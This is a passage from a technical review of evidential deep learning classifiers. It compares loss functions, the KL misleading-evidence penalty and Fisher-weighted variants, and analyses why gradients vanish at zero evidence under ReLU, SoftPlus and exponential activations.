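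For ten classes and zero evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and $S = 10$. The marginal likelihood loss is $\log 10 = 2.303$, and the expected cross-entropy is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/9 = 2.829$. The squared error is $0.81 + 9 \times 0.01 = 0.9$, and the variance adds $0.9/11 = 0.082$, for a total of 0.982.

| Evidence, ten classes | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
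|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.303 | 2.829 | 0.982 |
| 40 for the labelled class | 0.199 | 0.201 | 0.042 |
| 40 for one wrong class | 3.912 | 4.479 | 1.642 |
| 4,000 for one wrong class | 8.297 | 8.874 | 1.995 |

The squared-error loss never exceeds 2, the squared distance between two corners of the simplex. Raising the wrong evidence from 40 to 4,000 units adds only 0.35 to this loss but about 4.4 to each of the others.

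Sensoy and colleagues chose squared error because they had observed that the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable performance. They gave no figures for this comparison and left the theory to future work. Gao and colleagues also write that experimental results tend to favour squared error.

Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a bounded loss such as squared error restricts learning, because it is nearly the same for severe and moderate mistakes. With ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-100, squared error gave 43.0% accuracy under the exponential activation, while the expected cross-entropy and the marginal likelihood each gave about 76%. With SoftPlus, the figures were 15.7% and about 74%. The bound probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because squared error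 reached 75.7% when Pandey and Yu added a regulariser that raises evidence for the labelled class.

Averaging over the Dirichlet may matter less than the choice between squared error and a logarithmic loss. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the loss only at the Dirichlet's mean. For cross-entropy this gives $L_{\log}$, and for squared error it gives the error term without the variance, which is the loss R-EDL uses. The paper proves that the difference between the averaged and plug-in losses shrinks at least as fast as $1/S$.

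For cross-entropy, the proof requires the label's average probability to stay above some fixed positive value. The table shows why, since the two logarithmic losses differ by only 0.002 with 40 units of evidence for the correct class, but still differ by 0.58 with 4,000 units for a wrong class. On a task with 30 spoken words, Hayta and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the averaged and plug-in versions of each loss. Cross-entropy reached 96.88% when averaged and 96.84% when plug-in, and both versions of squared error reached 96.55%.

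### What the 2018 propositions guarantee

Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions about the squared-error loss on a single labelled example, including that the variance term for each class is always smaller than its error term. They conclude that the loss prioritizes fitting the label, and add that it rewards a smaller variance only when the extra evidence improves the fit.

That conclusion does not follow from the sizes of the terms. Suppose a ten-class network starts with no evidence for any class and then assigns the same large amount of evidence to all of them. The prediction stays uniform and the error stays at 0.9, but the variance falls towards zero, so the loss falls from 0.982 towards 0.9. The network lowers its loss by reporting more evidence, even though its prediction has not improved.

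Chen and colleagues object to the variance term for a related reason. It pushes the Dirichlet towards an infinitely narrow peak, which requires infinite evidence. But when labels are consistent, the error term pushes in the same direction, because the probability of the labelled class approaches 1 only as the evidence grows to infinity.

The other two propositions are that adding evidence for the labelled class always lowers the error term, and that removing some evidence from whichever wrong class has the most also lowers it. The published proofs leave out the variance, but differentiating the full loss shows that both results still hold for small changes.

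The result about wrong evidence does not extend to the other wrong classes. If there are three classes with evidence of 0, 40 and 20, and the first is the labelled class, the loss is 1.51. If the network removes all 20 units from the third class, the loss rises to 1.87, because nearly all the probability now goes to the second class. Spreading mistaken evidence across classes can therefore lower the loss, even when it increases the total.

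None of the propositions identifies a correct amount of evidence. They also compare losses at different outputs, but training changes weights that all examples share. A change that lowers the loss on one example may raise it on others, and at zero evidence the gradient may be too small to produce any change.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

Sensoy and colleagues describe how a network can still produce evidence for the wrong class after training. A network may learn that a large loop in an image is evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes have a similar loop, and for them this evidence is misleading. If such sixes are rare, weakening the response to loops may raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so training leaves the response in place.

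"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" treats some misleading evidence as acceptable as long as the correct class has more. But the total evidence is meant to shrink to zero for an example that the network cannot classify correctly, so the paper adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same.

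The calculation first removes the evidence for the labelled class, so that the penalty does not oppose correct evidence. This gives new parameters $\tilde\alpha$, with $\tilde\alpha_y = 1$ and $\tilde\alpha_k = \alpha_k$ for every other class. Their sum is $\tilde S = S - \alpha_y + 1$. The penalty is the divergence of this Dirichlet from the flat one:

$$R_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde S)}{\Gamma(K)\prod_{k}\Gamma(\tilde\alpha_k)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\tilde\alpha_k - 1)\big[\psi(\tilde\alpha_k) - \psi(\tilde S)\big]$$

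This equals the differential entropy of the flat distribution minus that of the Dirichlet with parameters $\tilde\alpha$. It is zero when no wrong class has evidence, no matter how much the labelled class has. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one wrong class and none for the others, it is 13.4, about eight times the squared-error loss on the same output.

Such a large penalty could dominate early training, when the network still misclassifies most examples. Sensoy and colleagues therefore increase its weight gradually. In epoch $t$, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, the loss for an example is

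$$L_{\mathrm{SE}} + \lambda_1 \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{10}\right) R_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with $\lambda_1 = 1$ in the original method. They wanted to stop the network from settling on flat distributions for examples that it might later learn to classify.

This gradual increase, called annealing, has become standard, as *Uncertainty-Aware Cross-Modal Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval via Evidential Learning* (2026) notes. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) keeps the ten-epoch schedule and the original reason for it. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) makes the length of the warm-up adjustable, and Hayta and colleagues set it to 400 epochs for cross-entropy and 600 for squared error. Ten epochs contain many more weight updates on a large dataset than on a small one, so the same schedule can have different effects.

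Hayta and colleagues also tested whether the penalty makes vacuity more useful. They withheld the predictions with the highest vacuity until 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct, then measured the share of all test recordings whose predictions were kept and correct. For a network trained with the expected cross-entropy, adding the penalty raised this share from 47.1% to 81.6%. For a softmax network, with vacuity computed from the exponentials of its logits, adding the penalty raised it from 62.0% to 80.4%.

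These results support the penalty, with two qualifications. An ordinary softmax network did better than any of these, at 88.4%, when the researchers ranked its predictions by entropy instead of vacuity. Their list of model variants shows no penalty for the plug-in networks, yet vacuity worked about as well for those as for the penalised networks. If the list is complete, a network can learn a useful vacuity without the penalty.

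Chen and colleagues reject the penalty because they think it goes beyond its purpose and destroys information carried by the amount of evidence. Their image classifier detected unfamiliar inputs better without it. This is compatible with the finding of Hayta and colleagues, who tested only familiar words and examined which predictions were wrong. A network could get better at ranking its mistakes but worse at recognising new kinds of input. The experiments also used different losses and data, so they do not show which difference matters.

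### How the penalty acts on each class

The derivative of the penalty shows how it changes the evidence for a wrong class $k$. Differentiating the formula, the digamma terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{\partial R_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial \alpha_k} = (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi_1(\alpha_k) - (\tilde S - K)\,\psi_1(\tilde S)$$

where $\psi_1$ is the trigamma function, the derivative of $\psi$. It is positive and decreases as its argument grows. The quantity $\tilde S - K$ is the total evidence for the wrong classes.

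Pandey and Yu give a different result in their appendix:

$$(\alpha_k - 1)\big[\psi_1(\alpha_k) - \psi_1(S - \alpha_y)\big]$$

This omits the cross terms. Changing $\alpha_k$ changes $\tilde S$, which appears in the term for every wrong class, so the second part must include the evidence for all wrong classes, not just class $k$. The argument $S - \alpha_y$ should also be $S - \alpha_y + 1$, because the labelled class keeps a parameter of 1. When only one wrong class has evidence, the original and corrected formulas agree for that class, apart from this shift, but not for the others.

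The omission can change the sign of the derivative. Suppose one of nine wrong classes has 40 units of evidence and the others have none. The correct derivative is 0.18 for the class with evidence and −0.81 for each of the other wrong classes. Adding one unit to one of those other classes lowers the penalty from 13.4 to 13.0, because it makes the Dirichlet less concentrated at one corner and therefore closer to flat. The formula in the appendix is never negative, so it wrongly implies that the penalty always reduces wrong evidence.

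The penalty is still lowest when there is no wrong evidence, and reducing the evidence for all wrong classes by the same proportion always lowers it. But while some wrong evidence remains, adding a small amount for another wrong class can also lower the penalty. With ReLU, this does not happen for a class with a negative logit, because a small change in the logit leaves the class's evidence at zero.

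The error does not affect Pandey and Yu's conclusion that the penalty cannot help an example with no evidence. Both formulas give zero for such an example, and the penalty does not depend on evidence for the labelled class.

### Simpler penalties

Pandey and Yu compare the KL penalty with two simpler ones from earlier work. One adds up the evidence for the wrong classes, and the other adds up the belief:

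$$R_{e} = \sum_{k \neq y} e_k, \qquad R_{b} = \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{e_k}{S}$$

Neither needs gamma functions or their derivatives. The table gives their values for ten classes when one wrong class has all the evidence. The numbers in parentheses are the derivatives with respect to that evidence.

| Wrong evidence | KL penalty | Summed evidence | Summed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 (0.55) | 1 (1) | 0.09 (0.08) |
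| 40 | 13.4 (0.18) | 40 (1) | 0.80 (0.004) |
| 4,000 | 52.9 (0.002) | 4,000 (1) | 0.998 (0.0000006) |

Penalising the sum of the misleading evidence gives a constant derivative with respect to that evidence, which works well with ReLU and SoftPlus. With the exponential activation, the derivative with respect to the logit equals the evidence, so 4,000 units of misleading evidence give a derivative of 4,000. Pandey and Yu warn that gradients this large can destabilise training.

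Summed belief has the opposite weakness, because it cannot exceed 1 and its derivative becomes negligible when the wrong evidence is very large, whichever activation the network uses. The KL penalty lies between the two. Its derivative with respect to the logit also shrinks under ReLU and SoftPlus, but with the exponential activation it is 7.2 at 40 units of wrong evidence and 9.0 at 4,000. Pandey and Yu correctly describe this derivative as increasing with the evidence, but it levels off at $K-1$ when a single wrong class has all the evidence.

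They also state that none of the three penalties has a gradient for the labelled class. This is incorrect for summed belief, because $S$ includes the labelled class's evidence. With 40 units of evidence for a wrong class and none for the labelled class, the summed belief is 0.80. Adding 40 units for the labelled class lowers it to 0.44 without removing any misleading evidence. This gradient is zero when there is no evidence for wrong classes, so it does not help at zero evidence either.

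### Weighting classes by Fisher information

Some evidence for a wrong class is reasonable. A badly written 4 may look much like a 9, but it is labelled only as a 4, so both the loss and the penalty push down the evidence for 9. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* that this makes the standard method underestimate the ambiguity of such images. Their method, I-EDL, gives less weight to errors on classes that already have a lot of evidence.

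The method starts from a statistical reading of squared error. Minimising it amounts to assuming that the label vector equals $p$ plus Gaussian noise, with the same variance for every class. Deng and colleagues let the variance depend on the evidence. They use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a draw of $p$ would tell an observer about the parameters $\alpha$. For a Dirichlet it is

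$$\mathcal{I}(\alpha) = \mathrm{diag}\big(\psi_1(\alpha_1), \dots, \psi_1(\alpha_K)\big) - \psi_1(S)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. They make the noise covariance proportional to the inverse of this matrix, so classes with more evidence have a larger variance. In the resulting loss, the matrix multiplies the squared differences between $y$ and $p$. Both vectors sum to one, so the part with $\psi_1(S)$ cancels and each class keeps a simple weight:

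$$L_{\mathcal{I}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \psi_1(\alpha_k)\Big[(\hat p_k - y_k)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_k)\Big] - \lambda_{\mathcal{I}} \log|\mathcal{I}(\alpha)|$$

The weight is 1.645 for a class with no evidence and 0.025 for a class with 40 units, so an error on the second class counts about one sixty-seventh as much. The determinant $|\mathcal{I}(\alpha)|$ comes from the Gaussian density and falls as evidence grows, so the last term, scaled by the coefficient $\lambda_{\mathcal{I}}$, discourages large amounts of evidence.

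The weighted error needs a restraint like this. With ten classes and no evidence, it is 1.615. If the network gives every class 40 units of evidence, the prediction remains uniform, but the weighted error falls to 0.022 because all the weights shrink. If it gives 40 units to a single wrong class and none to the others, the weighted error is 1.607, still slightly lower than with no evidence.

I-EDL also keeps the KL penalty and increases its weight throughout training. Deng and colleagues motivate the penalty with a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits a model's expected error on new data. The theorem they cite concerns distributions over network parameters, but they apply it to the Dirichlet over class probabilities and then simplify the result to the 2018 penalty. The bound therefore does not provide a guarantee about the trained network.

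The main tests of I-EDL used few-shot classification, where a classifier learns each new class from a few images. The classifier was a single layer trained on fixed features from mini-ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of birds. With five classes and one training image per class, I-EDL raised accuracy from 61.0% to 63.8%. It also raised the AUPR for detecting the birds, with total evidence as the score, from 65.4 to 74.8.

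With five images per class, the researchers also tested the two changes separately:

| Loss, with the KL penalty throughout | Accuracy (%) | AUPR, birds unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard squared error | 80.4 | 76.5 |
| Determinant term only | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Fisher weighting only | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Both | 82.0 | 82.5 |

The weighting accounts for most of the improvement in detection and works even without the determinant term. A likely reason is that the KL penalty also discourages the network from adding evidence to every class.

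I-EDL's advantage on CIFAR-10 is less certain. Deng and colleagues reported 89.2% accuracy for I-EDL and an AUPR of 83.0 with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, about 6 and 4 points above their figures for the standard method. Chen and colleagues later retrained the standard method and got results less than one point below I-EDL's on both measures, although the training conditions were not identical.

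## Why the gradient disappears at zero evidence

A network learns from a labelled example through the gradient, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each training step uses the gradient to move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If every derivative is zero for some example, that example has no effect on the weights, whatever its label. Pandey and Yu showed that this happens in an evidential classifier when the network gives no evidence for any class.

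They call such an input a zero-evidence sample, and a region of possible outputs that contains these samples a zero-evidence region. A reasonable model should put unfamiliar and difficult inputs there, so the region is not a defect in itself. But they show in Theorem 1 that if the network outputs zero evidence for a labelled example during training, the gradient of the evidential loss on that example is zero for all the weights.

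### The proof

The proof is shortest for the marginal likelihood loss, $\log S - \log \alpha_y$. A small increase in any $\alpha_k$ raises $S$ by the same amount, so the first term has derivative $1/S$ for every class. The second term depends only on the labelled class. With $y_k = 1$ for the labelled class and 0 for the others,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \frac{1}{S} - \frac{y_k}{\alpha_k}$$

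The concentration parameter is $\alpha_k = \varphi(o_k) + 1$, where $\varphi$ is the activation. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the logit also includes the slope of the activation, and the derivative with respect to a weight $w$ adds up the effects through all the logits:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = \left(\frac{1}{S} - \frac{y_k}{\alpha_k}\right)\varphi'(o_k), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k}\,\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial w}$$

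At zero evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and $S = K$. The factor in brackets is then $1/K - 1$ for the labelled class and $1/K$ for each of the others. With ten classes, these are −0.9 and 0.1. The loss would therefore fall quickly if the labelled class gained some evidence, but the slope of the activation removes this signal:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}'(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & o > 0 \\ 0 & o \le 0 \end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{SoftPlus}'(o) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-o}} \qquad \exp'(o) = e^{o}$$

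ReLU has zero slope for every negative logit and, by convention, at exactly zero, where it has a corner. SoftPlus and the exponential approach zero evidence only as the logit goes to negative infinity, and their slopes approach zero with it. Every term in the sum over classes is therefore zero under ReLU and tends to zero under the other two activations. A ReLU network can produce the zero-evidence outputs that the theorem describes, but the other networks can only approach them.

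The same argument works for the other two losses, because the activation's slope multiplies their derivatives too. The size of the signal this slope removes differs between the losses. The table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the labelled class's concentration parameter at zero evidence.

| Loss | Ten classes | A hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | −0.90 | −0.99 |
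| Expected cross-entropy | −1.54 | −1.63 |
| Expected squared error | −0.19 | −0.02 |

With squared error, the gradient is already small before the activation reduces it. One extra unit of evidence adds little to a probability of 1/100, and the squared-error gradient depends on the absolute size of that change, while the gradients of the logarithmic losses depend on its size relative to the probability. This may partly explain why squared error did so badly in Pandey and Yu's tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

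### How quickly the signal fades

If a ten-class network gives all ten logits the same value, the derivative of the marginal likelihood loss with respect to the labelled logit depends on that value and on the activation. The last column gives the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy with softmax, which is $p_k - y_k$.

| All ten logits | ReLU | SoftPlus | Exponential | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
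| 1 | −0.450 | −0.284 | −0.658 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.266 | −0.450 | −0.9 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.184 | −0.242 | −0.9 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.095 | −0.107 | −0.9 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.006 | −0.9 |
| −10 | 0 | −0.00004 | −0.00004 | −0.9 |

The softmax derivative stays at −0.9 because softmax does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The derivative reaches zero only when the network gives the labelled class a probability of one. As Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki note, it always lies between −1 and 1. An evidential network represents ignorance by the level of its logits, so the strength of its learning signal depends on that level.

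A derivative of −0.006 makes learning very slow, even though it isn't zero. Suppose all the logits start at −5, only the labelled one moves, and each step changes it by a tenth of its derivative. The labelled class then reaches a probability of one half after about 31 steps with softmax and about 1,700 with the exponential. If the logits start at −10, softmax still needs 31 steps, but the exponential needs about 245,000.

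In a real network, all the logits change during training, and many examples share the same weights. The theorem shows that a zero-evidence sample contributes nothing to the update, but other examples can still change the network's output for it. If a network produces no evidence for one handwritten 7, it may still learn from other sevens and start to produce evidence for this one. If every training example has zero evidence under ReLU, the gradient of the loss is zero, and the network cannot learn from the labels.

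*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) describes the problem more cautiously than the 2023 paper, which calls it a fundamental limitation that prevents models from learning from these samples. The later paper introduces it as activation-dependent "learning-freeze" behaviour, in which gradients become extremely small. It also acknowledges that the method is intended to give high uncertainty far from the training data. Theorem 1 has the same wording in both papers, but the softer description fits SoftPlus and the exponential better, since neither produces exactly zero evidence.

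### The role of the added 1

The gradient can also be written in a form that is easier to compare with softmax. Since $\hat p_k = \alpha_k/S$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = (\hat p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\varphi'(o_k)}{\alpha_k}$$

The first factor has the same form as the softmax gradient, so the two gradients differ only in the second factor. With the exponential activation, the second factor is $e_k/(e_k+1)$, which is close to 1 when the class has a lot of evidence and close to zero when it has little.

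If the network used $\alpha_k = \exp(o_k)$ without adding 1, the case Malinin and Gales analysed, this factor would always be 1 and the gradient would be the same as for softmax. For example, doubling the evidence for a class from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles $\alpha_k$ without the added 1, but with it $\alpha_k$ only rises from 1.01 to 1.02, which barely affects the prediction or the loss.

Chen and colleagues replace the added constant 1 with an adjustable $\lambda$, which changes the factor for the exponential to $e_k/(e_k+\lambda)$. With all ten logits at −5, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 strengthens the gradient for the labelled class from −0.006 to −0.057. With SoftPlus, the gradient grows by about the same ratio. Chen and colleagues proposed the change for other reasons, but it also delays the loss of gradient.

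Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested versions with and without the added 1. On CIFAR-100, the versions without it generally had a lower negative log-likelihood, meaning they put more probability on the correct classes. A stronger gradient at low evidence would produce this result, but Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki did not measure gradients, and the versions also differed in other ways.

Another activation function cannot solve the problem as long as evidence must be non-negative. If a smooth function is never negative and reaches zero at some logit, that logit is a minimum, so the slope there is zero. If the function only approaches zero as the logit falls, it has to flatten out. ReLU has a corner at zero instead of a smooth minimum, but it is flat for all negative logits.

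Hidden units with ReLU have a similar fault, called the dead neuron problem. A common remedy is Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs. Pandey and Yu reject it for the output layer because it would produce negative evidence, which makes no sense as a count of observations. They instead keep the usual activations and add a term to the loss.

Evidential regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has a similar problem. The network outputs the predicted value and three parameters that describe its uncertainty. One of these, also written $\alpha$, must be greater than 1, so the network applies SoftPlus to a raw output and adds 1. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient for this raw output tends to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the reported uncertainty is very high. A version for predicting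 several numbers at once uses the hyperbolic tangent and loses its gradient in the same way.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model cannot learn from examples in this area, but their proof covers only the parameter $\alpha$. The predicted value has no activation, so it can still have a gradient while $\alpha$ is stuck. It loses this gradient only if the parameter $v$ also approaches zero. In classification, the prediction and the uncertainty both come from the evidence, so they lose their gradients together.

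### Does the exponential learn faster?

Pandey and Yu state in Theorem 2 that if all the logits are zero or negative, the exponential activation gives a larger update to the weights than SoftPlus or ReLU. They conclude that training is most effective with the exponential.

The proof compares the slopes. For the same logit, the slope of the exponential is $1 + \exp(o_k)$ times that of SoftPlus, and the slope of ReLU is zero. The proof then inserts these slopes into the sum over classes for a weight $w$, and concludes that

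$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)_{\exp} \ge \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)_{\mathrm{SoftPlus}} \ge \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = 0$$

The inequality cannot hold in this form, because derivatives can be negative. In the example with all logits at −1, the derivatives for the labelled logit are −0.242, −0.184 and 0, which is the opposite order. The intended comparison is presumably between the sizes of the updates, regardless of sign.

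The claim about size also fails for some weights, because the terms in the sum have different signs. Suppose the labelled class has a logit of −2, one wrong class has a logit of 0, and the other eight have logits of −2. Suppose also that a weight in an earlier layer raises the logits of the labelled class and the first wrong class equally and does not affect the rest.

| Contribution to the derivative | SoftPlus | Exponential |
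|---|---|---|
| Through the labelled class | −0.096 | −0.108 |
| Through the wrong class | 0.042 | 0.082 |
| Total | −0.053 | −0.026 |

Each contribution is larger under the exponential, but the positive one grows more, so more of the total cancels. As a result, the update to this weight is about twice as large with SoftPlus. The proof also incorrectly assumes that the derivative of the loss with respect to the evidence is the same under all three activations. The derivative differs because the same logits give different amounts of evidence. Pandey and colleagues repeat the theorem in 2025 with essentially the same proof.

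A narrower version of the claim is correct. With the marginal likelihood loss and no positive logits, the loss's derivative with respect to the labelled class's logit is always larger in magnitude under the exponential than under SoftPlus. The exponential also gives that class more evidence, which makes the loss less sensitive to further evidence, but never by enough to cancel the exponential's steeper slope.

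This advantage disappears as evidence approaches zero. The ratio of the exponential's slope to SoftPlus's, $1 + \exp(o_k)$, is 2 at a logit of 0, 1.37 at −1 and 1.007 at −5. Pandey and Yu also argue that the exponential has the smallest zero-evidence region. If that region includes any output with at most 0.01 units of evidence per class, it covers logits up to −4.605 for the exponential and −4.600 for SoftPlus, a difference too small to matter. Both have a clear advantage over ReLU, whose region extends up to 0.

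The 2023 paper states that the exponential's gradient is $1 + \exp(o_k)$ times SoftPlus's "for same evidence values", but that ratio holds for equal logits. At 0.01 units of evidence, both activations have a slope of about 0.01. ReLU has a slope of 1 there, so it gives the strongest signal of the three until the evidence reaches zero, where its slope is zero.

The exponential performed worse than other choices in some experiments. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compared six evidential set-ups on four image collections, starting from a pretrained ResNet-18, and found that none was best on every collection. On CIFAR-100, the exponential version had the lowest accuracy. Among its predictions with confidence above 0.8, a reported 18.2% were wrong, compared with 5.3% for a SoftPlus version without the added 1. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the exponential was again among the least accurate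 but had some of the best-calibrated probabilities.

In Pandey and Yu's results, which activation is more accurate also depends on the weight of the misleading-evidence penalty. On CIFAR-100 with the marginal likelihood loss, the exponential was more accurate than SoftPlus under a weak penalty, but with a weight of 1, SoftPlus reached 37.6% accuracy and the exponential only 2.6%. A steeper activation strengthens the gradients of both the penalty and the loss.

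### When a wrong class has the evidence

Under ReLU, an example can lose part of its gradient before it reaches the zero-evidence region. The derivative for the labelled logit includes ReLU's slope at that logit as a factor, so the derivative is zero whenever the labelled logit is zero or negative, even if other classes have plenty of evidence.

Suppose one wrong class has a logit of 5 and the other nine classes, including the labelled one, have logits of −1. The derivatives are:

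| | Labelled class | Wrong class with logit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.067 |
| SoftPlus | −0.190 | 0.056 |
| Exponential | −0.267 | 0.918 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | −0.998 | 0.978 |

All four networks lower the wrong logit, but the ReLU network does not raise the labelled one. If training continues in this way, the wrong evidence falls to zero and the example enters the zero-evidence region without having gained any evidence for its label. The network can then no longer learn the right answer from this example.

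This partial loss of signal affects many more outputs than the total loss at zero evidence. As a rough model of an untrained network, suppose the ten logits are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. All ten would be negative for about one example in a thousand, but the labelled logit would be negative for half of the examples. Those examples could still lower the evidence for wrong classes, but only training on other examples could raise the evidence for their labels.

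The second column of the table shows a separate weakness of both ReLU and SoftPlus. For a wrong class, the derivative of the marginal likelihood loss is $\varphi'(o_k)/S$. The slope of either function is at most 1 and $S$ is at least $K$, so this derivative cannot exceed $1/K$, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. It shrinks as the wrong evidence grows, because $S$ grows with it. In a ten-class network under ReLU, the derivative is 0.02 for a wrong class with 40 units of evidence and 0.00025 for one with 4,000.

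With the exponential, the derivative for a wrong class is $e_k/S$, which approaches 1 as the class's evidence grows. It is 0.8 for 40 units of evidence and 0.998 for 4,000. Comparing the activations at equal evidence exaggerates the difference, because a ReLU network would need a logit of 4,000 to produce 4,000 units, while the exponential needs only 8.3. At a logit of 8.3, the ReLU derivative is 0.055, which is still only about one-eighteenth of the exponential's. The exponential's ability to correct large mistakes is therefore a stronger argument for using it than its behaviour near zero evidence.

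### Why the penalty cannot restore the signal

Pandey and Yu argue that ReLU and SoftPlus networks need a misleading-evidence penalty because the loss alone corrects large amounts of wrong evidence very slowly. They state in Corollary 1 that such a penalty cannot help a model learn from zero-evidence samples.

The KL penalty does not depend on evidence for the labelled class, and it is at its minimum when the wrong classes have no evidence. At zero evidence, its derivatives with respect to evidence are therefore zero even before they are multiplied by the activation's slope.

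The simpler penalty, which sums the evidence for the wrong classes, has a constant derivative with respect to that evidence, even at zero. Under ReLU, the zero slope still prevents this gradient from reaching the logits. Under SoftPlus and the exponential, a small gradient remains, but it pushes the wrong logits further down and has no direct effect on the labelled one.

Near zero evidence, the gradient of the KL penalty shrinks faster than the gradient of the loss. With the exponential activation and all ten logits at −5, the penalty's derivative for each wrong logit is about 0.00003, compared with −0.006 for the labelled logit from the marginal likelihood loss. When the evidence is small, halving it halves the loss gradient but cuts the penalty gradient to about a quarter. With SoftPlus or the exponential, the penalty therefore does little to hold an example at very low evidence, and the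 example stays there because the loss gradient is too small to move it quickly.

The penalty has a much stronger effect further from the zero-evidence region, where the wrong classes still have substantial evidence. It lowers that evidence without adding any for the labelled class, which moves the example towards zero evidence. These updates can also lower the labelled class's logit, because the classes share most of the network's weights. If the labelled class has not gained evidence by the time the wrong classes have lost theirs, neither the loss nor the penalty gives the example a useful gradient.

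## How training examples reach zero evidence, and what it costs

Chance alone would put very few training examples at zero evidence. In the earlier model of an untrained network with random logits, all ten logits are negative for one example in 1,024. With a hundred classes the share is one in $2^{100}$, so no real dataset would contain such an example. But Pandey and Yu trained a ReLU network on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 with a strong misleading-evidence penalty. The trained network gave almost no evidence for any of the 50,000 training images, so training must have driven their evidence down.

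### How training moves examples towards zero evidence

Suppose an example's gradient affects only its own logits. Half of all examples start with a negative logit for the labelled class. Under ReLU, these examples would lose their evidence for the wrong classes without gaining any for the labelled class, and would end with zero evidence.

A real network uses the same weights for every example, so training on other images of the same class can raise the labelled logit enough to restore the example's evidence. Images of other classes tend to lower that logit, and they are far more numerous: nine in ten images when there are ten classes, and 99 in 100 when there are 100. The table compares these effects for an idealised, untrained ReLU network in which half the logits are negative and the rest equal 1. Each entry is the average contribution per training image to the derivative for one positive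 logit. "Up" means a training step raises the logit.

| Source | Ten classes | A hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood loss, images of this class | 0.044 up | 0.0049 up |
| Marginal likelihood loss, all other images | 0.058 down | 0.0066 down |
| Squared error, images of this class | 0.011 up | 0.00013 up |
| Squared error, all other images | 0.010 down | 0.00012 down |
| KL penalty with $\lambda_1 = 1$ | 0.27 down | 0.31 down |

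Each image of the class affects the logit much more than an image of another class does, so the effects of the two groups nearly cancel. On balance, the marginal likelihood loss lowers the logit slightly and squared error raises it slightly. At full weight, the penalty's effect is much larger than either of these net effects. With the marginal likelihood loss, the penalty matches the upward effect at a weight of about 0.16 for ten classes and 0.016 for a hundred. With squared error, those weights are 0.04 and 0.0004.

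These weights do not predict when a real network fails, because in practice the penalty starts at zero and grows over several epochs, and the network usually learns something in the meantime. But if it has not yet learned to tell the classes apart, the marginal likelihood loss does little to keep the evidence from falling. When a network gives every class the same evidence, this loss is $\log K$ at any level of evidence, while the penalty keeps falling as the evidence falls. Successful training may therefore depend on the network learning useful features before the penalty becomes strong.

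Pandey and Yu similarly argue that training tends to move images with strong evidence for a wrong class and weak evidence for the correct one into the zero-evidence region. They illustrate this with a two-class diagram. Their only plot of individual images during training covers four images.

### Four handwritten digits

For that experiment, Pandey and Yu trained two versions of LeNet on only four randomly chosen MNIST training images. One version used softmax with cross-entropy, and the other used ReLU evidence with squared error and no penalty. Neither had the dropout that Sensoy and colleagues used in 2018.

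Both networks began with 0% accuracy, and the softmax network reached 100% after a few iterations. The evidential network reached only 50%. It classified the images labelled 3 and 6 correctly, but its total evidence for the other two images fell to zero within a few iterations and stayed there through iteration 100, where the plot ends.

This result matches what the gradient proof predicts and shows that examples can get stuck without any penalty. The comparison with softmax is weaker because the two networks also used different losses. Pandey and colleagues repeated the experiment in their 2025 paper. They note that the training curves show one representative run, so the result does not measure how often images get stuck.

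The lack of dropout may also matter, because dropout makes the logits for the same image vary from one training pass to the next. With dropout, the logit for an image's labelled class might occasionally be positive even if it is usually negative, and the image would then contribute some gradient.

### Counting low evidence on CIFAR-100

For the larger count, Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with the marginal likelihood loss and $\lambda_1 = 1$, then averaged each training image's evidence over the hundred classes. An average of 0.01 means a total of one unit of evidence and a vacuity of 0.99, so the first column of counts includes images with near-zero evidence as well as those with exactly zero.

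| Activation | Images with average evidence ≤ 0.01 | Images with average evidence > 1 | Test accuracy (%) |
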